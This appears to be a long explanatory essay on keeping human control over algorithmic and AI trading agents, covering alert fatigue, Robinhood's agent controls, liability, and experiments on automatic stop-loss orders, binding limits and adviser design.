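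The people monitoring the trades did no better than the pop-ups. The team that usually watched such orders was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market fell, the covering team phoned other desks and searched the news to find out why. A third team's software hid most of the alerts from its staff, who emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

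The trader found the mistake after noticing that the desk's positions looked wrong. The case therefore supports setting hard limits and giving people a way to stop trading, but it provides less support for relying on their approval. Because a person entered the order by mistake, the case can't show how well people judge trades that a model has chosen.

### When approval becomes a formality

The PRA concluded that traders could click through the warnings "with ease". If most warnings are false alarms, a trader has little reason to read the next one closely, so adding more may make each one less useful.

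The same thing can happen when a person approves a model's trades. Suppose Maria connects an AI agent that proposes ten trades a day, and one in 500 contains a serious mistake. That makes 2,500 trades and about five mistakes a year. Checking each trade for two minutes would take her about 83 hours a year, or nearly 17 hours for each mistake she might catch. After a few weeks without finding any, she will probably start approving trades at a glance.

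The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more general version of this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where engineers automated what they could and left people to watch the machines and take over in an emergency. She argued that people do this job badly because they can't concentrate for long on a screen where almost nothing happens. They also lose skills they no longer practise, which leaves them poorly prepared to take over. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or uses more information, the person can't check each decision in time.

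Bainbridge's argument applies closely to trading models. Firms often use a model because it can handle more information than a trader, and then ask a trader to confirm that its decisions are right. The trader can check whether an order is far too large, but a computer can do this more reliably. The trader will find it much harder to judge whether the trade is a good one, because the model may have based it on more information than the trader can handle.

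Citigroup's staff had too many alerts rather than too few, and an earlier accident there shows why the order of alerts matters. In May 2018, an exchange rejected both a purchase and a matching sale that staff were handling for a client. The monitoring software didn't put the largest or most urgent alerts first, and staff saw that the purchase had been rejected but didn't notice in time that the sale had been too. Citigroup bought 2 million shares without selling any and lost $2.7 million.

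Requiring a person's approval can be a real check. AllPath's operator had only six rule changes to consider and vetoed two of them. People are more likely to think about a decision if they make it rarely and have time to understand it. By contrast, clients of the Indian robo-adviser could place a whole list of trades with one click.

ESMA recommends making soft warnings harder to dismiss, for example by requiring traders to re-enter the order's details. Having to type in the total value might have helped the trader at Citigroup. But people can learn to retype numbers without thinking, so this requirement does not replace a hard block.

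### AI agents for the public

On 27 May 2026, the trading app Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents that could trade shares for them. Robinhood had about 27 million customers with money in their accounts, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card*, though only some will use an agent. The agents come from other companies or from the customers themselves. They can trade without the customer approving each transaction, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026).

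Robinhood (2026) announced four main controls:

| Control | What it lets the customer do |
|---|---|
| Separate account | Limit how much money the agent can use |
| Order previews | See some trades before the agent places them |
| Alerts | Learn about each trade the agent makes |
| Disconnection | Cut off the agent at any time with one tap |

The separate account is the most dependable of these controls because it works even if the customer isn't paying attention. If Maria deposits $5,000 and the agent can only buy shares with that money, she can't lose more than $5,000. The other controls depend on her noticing a problem, and an alert comes too late for her to block the trade.

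The previews are also limited. Axios reports that customers can preview trades if they want to, but Robinhood itself promises previews only "when appropriate", for trades that the customer asks the agent to place. Customers can choose to approve every purchase an agent makes with a Robinhood credit card, but the company announced no such setting for share trades.

Disconnecting the agent is similar to using a kill switch, but Robinhood didn't promise that disconnecting it would cancel orders the agent had already placed. The company warns in its disclosures that AI-driven strategies may move quickly and "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

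A broker could help show whether customers review trades before approving them by publishing how many previewed trades customers reject and how long they spend looking at each one. If customers approved 99.9 percent of trades within two seconds, their approval would probably be a formality, although a very good agent might also deserve a high approval rate. The broker could distinguish between these explanations by testing whether customers reject a few deliberately faulty trades made with pretend money.

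### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake?

Robinhood's terms state that customers assume all risk for the agents' orders and that the company doesn't "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. Its support team can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did, which may help in a dispute, but Robinhood doesn't promise compensation.

Other companies have similar terms. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared the disclosures of several platforms and found that all of them left the risk of investment decisions with the customer. Their controls differ more:

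| Service | Main controls |
|---|---|
| Public's Agents | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi's Composer | Customer sets the trading rules in advance and can test them on past data |
| Coinbase for Agents | Separate account, with limits on money, types of asset and size of trades |

Coinbase's limit on trade size is the closest of these to a hard block. It could stop an agent from putting a customer's whole deposit into one trade by mistake.

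In February, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent everything it had, which it valued at about $250,000. Within the previous three days, the OpenAI employee who built it had given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". The bot wasn't connected to a brokerage account, but an agent with one could misunderstand an instruction in the same way. A cap on the size of payments would have protected the money much better than telling the bot to make no mistakes.

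Investor insurance doesn't cover such mistakes. In the United States, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer if a brokerage fails and the customer's assets are missing. It doesn't cover a fall in an investment's value or a trade the customer never intended.

Under this arrangement, Robinhood's customers are responsible for everything their agents do, but many have no practical way to check an agent's reasoning or stop a trade in time. A professional firm in Europe is also fully responsible for algorithms it buys from others, but RTS 6 requires it to have trained staff, test its software and understand how it works. Most private investors can do little of this.

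### Lawmakers and professional traders respond

On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins a letter with 13 questions about AI trading agents. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that they requested a reply by 31 July. They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or an investment adviser. They also worried that brokers could avoid their usual duties to investors by describing the agents as other companies' tools.

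They were also concerned about herding. If many agents learn from similar data, they might all sell the same shares at once, as quantitative funds did in August 2007. Having each customer approve trades wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because each sale could look sensible on its own. A broker or exchange is better placed to notice because it can see many customers' orders together.

By July, with those questions still unanswered, Robinhood had added options to its service and was preparing to add cryptocurrency, according to Finder. Limits on an agent matter more with options, because some options trades can lose more than the customer put in.

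Professional traders were more cautious about handing over control. In the November article *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported that they expected to keep their jobs for some time, citing the risk of agents going rogue and the value of human relationships. A survey reported by Lyudvig (2026) in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* found that nearly half of the firms questioned were already using generative AI, so firms can evidently use a lot of AI without letting it trade alone.

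Some people in cryptocurrency expect much faster change. Alex Svanevik, who runs the data company Nansen, predicted that by 2028 most people would trade through agents instead of "clicking buttons on a user interface" (Ang, 2026, *Who's trading your crypto?*). Nansen may benefit if this happens, just as traders benefit if firms continue to need them. The two predictions also concern different customers. A person trading cryptocurrency can connect an agent in minutes and risk only their own money, while a trader at a large firm must first satisfy clients, risk managers and regulators.

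## Can people keep some control without letting the old mistakes back in?

People can probably keep some control without repeating the old mistakes if they make their choices before trading starts and can't easily reverse them in a bad week. A good design has to make people willing to use the model and preserve most of its benefit. In Pisa, people were slightly more willing to use the overridable algorithm than the binding one, but it preserved much less of the benefit.

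### Choosing at the start

Maria can decide in advance how much risk to take, what the program may trade, and how large a loss should stop it. She can make these choices without judging a trade on the evening it happens. They protect her less if she can change them at any time, since shortening the 200-day average just before a sale has the same effect as vetoing it. She could limit changes to the first weekend of each quarter, when the market is closed. There is little evidence on whether such choices satisfy people who want a say over individual trades.

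She could also give the program only part of her money and trade the rest herself. Suppose she keeps back $10,000 of her $100,000, and her own trades earn no more than cash on average. With the version of the program that earns 10 points a year above cash, this costs her about $1,000 a year. Switching the whole program off after every losing month would cost her about $3,900. The small account is therefore worth the cost if it stops her from interfering with the large one. But it might make her want to trade more, or a lucky streak might make her think she should run the whole account. No trading experiment seems to have tested whether a small account makes people more or less likely to interfere.

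### Orders that sell automatically

The best evidence for rules fixed in advance comes from *The Causal Effect of Stop-Loss and Take-Gain Orders on the Disposition Effect* (Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy, 2017). A stop-loss order automatically sells an investment if its price falls to a chosen level, and a take-gain order automatically sells it if the price rises to a chosen level.

In the experiment, 72 students in Konstanz traded six invented assets over about 30 rounds. Each round, an asset's price rose by 6 percent or fell by 5 percent. Each asset had its own fixed chance of rising, between 40 and 60 percent, which the students didn't know. An asset that had risen a lot was more likely to have a high chance of rising, so it made sense to sell assets that had lost value.

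One group could only buy and sell by hand. A second group set an upper and a lower price limit whenever they bought an asset, and the computer sold it if the price reached either limit. A third group set the same kind of limits, but the computer only reminded them of their plan and left the sale to them.

| Group | Share of gains realised | Share of losses realised | Disposition effect |
|---|---|---|---|
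| No limits | 14.1% | 5.9% | 0.082 |
| Automatic sales | 14.6% | 25.2% | −0.106 |
| Reminders only | 13.8% | 5.0% | 0.088 |

Automatic sales made people realise about four times as many of their losses and left their gains almost unchanged. Reminders achieved nothing, because even with a written plan and a prompt at the right moment, people still had to sell at a loss themselves.

The students with automatic sales kept a lot of control. They could change their limits in any round, set limits so extreme that the price would never reach them, or buy an asset back at the same price right after the computer sold it. Fischbacher and colleagues report that they didn't buy their losing assets back. People seem to find it much easier to leave a sale alone than to make it themselves. However, 7 of the 22 people in the main analysis of this group never used a limit.

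For Maria, this suggests that her stopping rule should switch the program off automatically instead of emailing her. She also needs something to keep her from switching it off early, because people often abandon a losing model too soon, and nothing in the experiment stopped participants from selling before the price reached their limit.

Selling losing investments isn't always right, either. *When the disposition effect proves to be rational*, which reports an experiment with 193 professional traders, separates out markets where prices tend to return to an earlier level. In those markets, holding a losing investment can be the better choice, and an automatic sale would lock in the loss.

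### Limits that people can move

Limits work much less well when traders revise them under pressure. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025) compared people's plans with what they later did. Their data included 187,521 customers of an online broker that required a loss limit and a gain limit for every new position but let customers change them later. Most of the trades were bets on currencies with borrowed money.

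Customers most often planned to cut losses early and let gains run. Once a position was losing, they most often moved the loss limit further away. When it was winning, they usually closed it by hand before it reached the gain limit. Allowing for borrowed money, the median position began with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points further away than its loss limit. By the time customers closed their positions, the loss limit was 5.5 points further away than the gain limit.

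The traders might have learned something in the meantime that justified the change, so Heimer and colleagues also ran experiments with simple bets. Participants could repeatedly stake 50 cents on an even chance of doubling or losing it, for up to 26 rounds. The share who took the first bet was 13 percentage points higher when they could set binding limits in advance. Their average gain limit was more than three times their loss limit. People without limits did the opposite, and were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it.

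In another version, participants could ignore their limits. Just as many people took the first bet, but most then broke their plans. Limits that people can ignore may therefore do harm by drawing them into risks they would otherwise have avoided. Heimer and colleagues raise this concern about an EU rule on reporting falls in value to clients, which encourages investors to think about a loss limit without holding them to it.

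The bets were fair, so keeping to a plan couldn't raise anyone's average winnings. But some people were willing to accept binding limits, which is encouraging because it shows that they value restricting their own later choices. However, very few people in Pisa gave that as a reason for keeping their algorithm.

Investors can also use an automatic order to hold on to a losing position if they place it after the loss. De Winne, Palan and Luong (2026), in *Retail Investors’ Disposition Effect and Order Choices*, found that investors with a losing position were more likely to ask for at least their purchase price, and to leave the order open until they cancelled it. Such an order is automatic, but it sells only if the loss disappears. Maria should choose her limit before she has a loss.

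### Making an override wait

One compromise is to let Maria change her limits after a delay. If her account has fallen 9 percent and she wants to move her stopping point from 10 to 15 percent, the new limit could take effect a month later. Vetoes and changes to position size could take effect after two days.

Waiting periods for overriding a trading model appear to be untested. They are meant to give fear time to pass, but reminders failed in Konstanz, which is a reason to doubt that waiting would work. If people disliked selling losing investments only because they were upset at the time, reminding them of their calmer plan should have helped. Maria may be just as unwilling to accept a loss after waiting from Tuesday to Thursday.

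Waiting also makes good overrides less valuable. Suppose she wants to override the program 20 times in a year. Two of these overrides are based on solid facts and would save $500 each immediately, but only $250 each after a two-day delay. The other 18 come from nerves and cost $60 each. Without the delay, she gains $1,000 and loses $1,080, a net loss of $80. With it, she gains only $500 from the good overrides, so the delay helps her only if it makes her drop at least half of the nervous ones.

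The kill switch has to work at once because a malfunction can't be left running for two days. To stop her from using the switch to get around the delay, the program could be set to restart on the next trading day unless she records a specific fault.

Requiring a written reason for each override is another idea that no trading experiment supports. People can invent a reason, and writing it down may make them more attached to it. The requirement is more useful if the reason must be a fact that someone else could check, such as a faulty price feed.

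### Keeping score against the untouched model

Maria learns more from her written reasons when she can compare them with results, so she tracks an imaginary second account that starts with the same money and includes every trade the program would have made without her. The example below covers one year and ignores trading costs.

| Month | What Maria did | Her reason | What the program would have done | Effect of the override |
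|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Bought 121 shares two weeks late, at $421 | Worried about an election | Bought them at $412 | −$1,089 |
| June | Sold 61 shares at $430 and bought them back at $445 | Thought prices were too high | Kept them | −$915 |
| August | Blocked a sale of 121 shares | Price feed showed $44 instead of $440 | Sold at $440 and bought back at $444 | +$484 |
| October | Sold 121 shares a week early, at $431 | Expected bad news | Sold them at $423 | +$968 |
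| Total | | | | −$552 |

Without the table, Maria might remember October as proof of her skill. She might not count February as a loss, since she still made money on the shares she bought late.

The record must include overrides that are still open, valued at current prices. Otherwise she could end the successful ones quickly and leave the others out of the total. Gödker and colleagues found signs of such selective accounting outside the laboratory too. After they adjusted for actual performance, Dutch investors who had sold more winners than losers still thought their portfolios had done better than other people's.

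The total isn't enough to tell whether her overrides help. She would need about 400 overrides to show that they hurt her 55 percent of the time, the same number needed for a model's trades, and making that many would take a century at four a year. She can collect evidence faster by also recording the overrides she considered but didn't make. Grouping them by reason may also help. In this example, the one override based on a checkable fault made money, while the other three together lost $1,036.

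In the closest thing to a test, an experiment by Filiz and colleagues, students used the computer more after seeing what it would have earned them. But practice can also make people rely less on a good algorithm, as it did for the students Tse and colleagues studied. A running comparison could also backfire after a lucky year by making Maria think she trades better than her program.

### Explaining the model

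Other designs leave people free to override the model but try to make them trust it enough not to. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021) tested explanations with 449 people who ran an imaginary lemonade stand. The game covered 14 simulated days and took about 13 minutes. Each day, players saw a weather forecast and decided how many cups to make. From the third day they also received advice, which they could accept or ignore.

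The algorithm gave perfect advice until day 7, when it advised every player to make ten cups and nobody wanted any. The next day, use of its advice fell by 41 percent among players who had received no explanation, by 16 percent among those who had read what kinds of data it used, and by 21 percent among those who had read that it was 90 percent certain.

A few words of explanation thus made players much more forgiving. This helped them in this case because the advice became accurate again. But the explanations didn't help them work out why the advice had failed or whether it would fail again, and the same words might have kept them following a broken algorithm. The statement about certainty is the most defensible because it was roughly true and prepared players for an occasional mistake.

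From day 11, players could also let the algorithm decide for them before seeing its advice. The share using the algorithm in either way rose from 66 to 94 percent. Each game coin was worth only 2 cents, so many players may have wanted to save effort. Still, some people will readily give up control when little is at stake.

A fuller explanation of the model had less effect than the ability to adjust its forecasts in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, a 2025 study by Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues. The 280 participants forecast hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. Among those who saw graphs of how each factor changed the model's forecast, 63.9 percent chose to use the model, compared with 60.2 percent of those who saw no graphs, a difference that could easily be chance. Being able to adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes raised the share from 51.1 to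 73.9 percent.

The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the graphs. Participants saw them only once, before making their forecasts, and may not have studied them. But bicycle rentals are easier to explain than share prices, because people know that fewer people cycle in the rain. If clear graphs make so little difference with rentals, explaining a complicated trading model probably won't persuade many people to leave it alone, though it may still help them check the model for faults.

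### Giving the adviser a face

Back, Morana and Spann (2021), in *Do Robo-Advisors Make Us Better Investors?*, studied a robo-adviser in a market much like the one in Konstanz. Half of the 195 participants in the first experiment could type questions to the adviser, called Charles, who had a picture and made small talk. When they asked for advice, Charles told them to buy the asset with the highest price and sell the rest, which was the most profitable strategy on average.

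The disposition effect was 0.06 without access to Charles and −0.07 with it. As with automatic sales, the improvement came mainly from selling more losers. But the best strategy would have scored about −0.45, so access moved people only about a quarter of the way there. They still made every decision themselves, and a fifth never asked for advice.

A second experiment, with 259 people, compared Charles with a plain button that gave the same advice. The disposition effect was practically the same in both groups, but 32 percent of people never asked Charles for advice, compared with 12 percent who never pressed the button. Back and colleagues suggest that asking a human-like adviser for help makes people feel less independent. The extra work of typing a question may also have put people off, although they sent Charles plenty of other messages.

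Those who did ask Charles followed the advice slightly more closely, but this difference could be due to chance. People with Charles also felt less responsible for their results. This may make it easier for them to sell a losing investment, because they can blame someone else for buying it, but it could also make them abandon the adviser sooner. In Szeli's experiment, people gave up soonest on an algorithm that was also named Charles, so a plain button looks like the safer choice.

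### Showing results less often

Maria might also interfere less if she saw fewer losses. The theory behind this is myopic loss aversion, in which people react more strongly to losses than to gains and tend to judge results over short periods. Heimer and colleagues cite research in which people took more risk when they received results less often.

They illustrate the idea with a bet that has an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1. The chance of a loss is one in two after a single bet, but only one in four after two. Now suppose that losing a dollar feels two and a half times as bad as winning one feels good. The average feeling from each bet is:

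One bet seen alone: ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 × 2.5 = −0.25

Two bets seen together: ¼ × 4 + ½ × 1 − ¼ × 2 × 2.5 = +0.25

Somebody who sees the result of each bet separately will want to stop, while somebody who sees only the combined result of the same bets will be happy to continue.

At a Sharpe ratio of 1, only 31 percent of quarters are losses, so Maria would see about one loss a year if she looked once a quarter, compared with 120 if she looked every evening. She would also have only four occasions a year on which a result might tempt her to override the program.

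This research measured how much risk people accept, so we can only infer that showing results less often would reduce overrides. Hiding results is also a bad idea if the program doesn't work, since Maria would take longer to find out. To reduce this danger, the program could alert her immediately if an order didn't match its rules and switch itself off at her loss limit, but otherwise show her balance only once a quarter.
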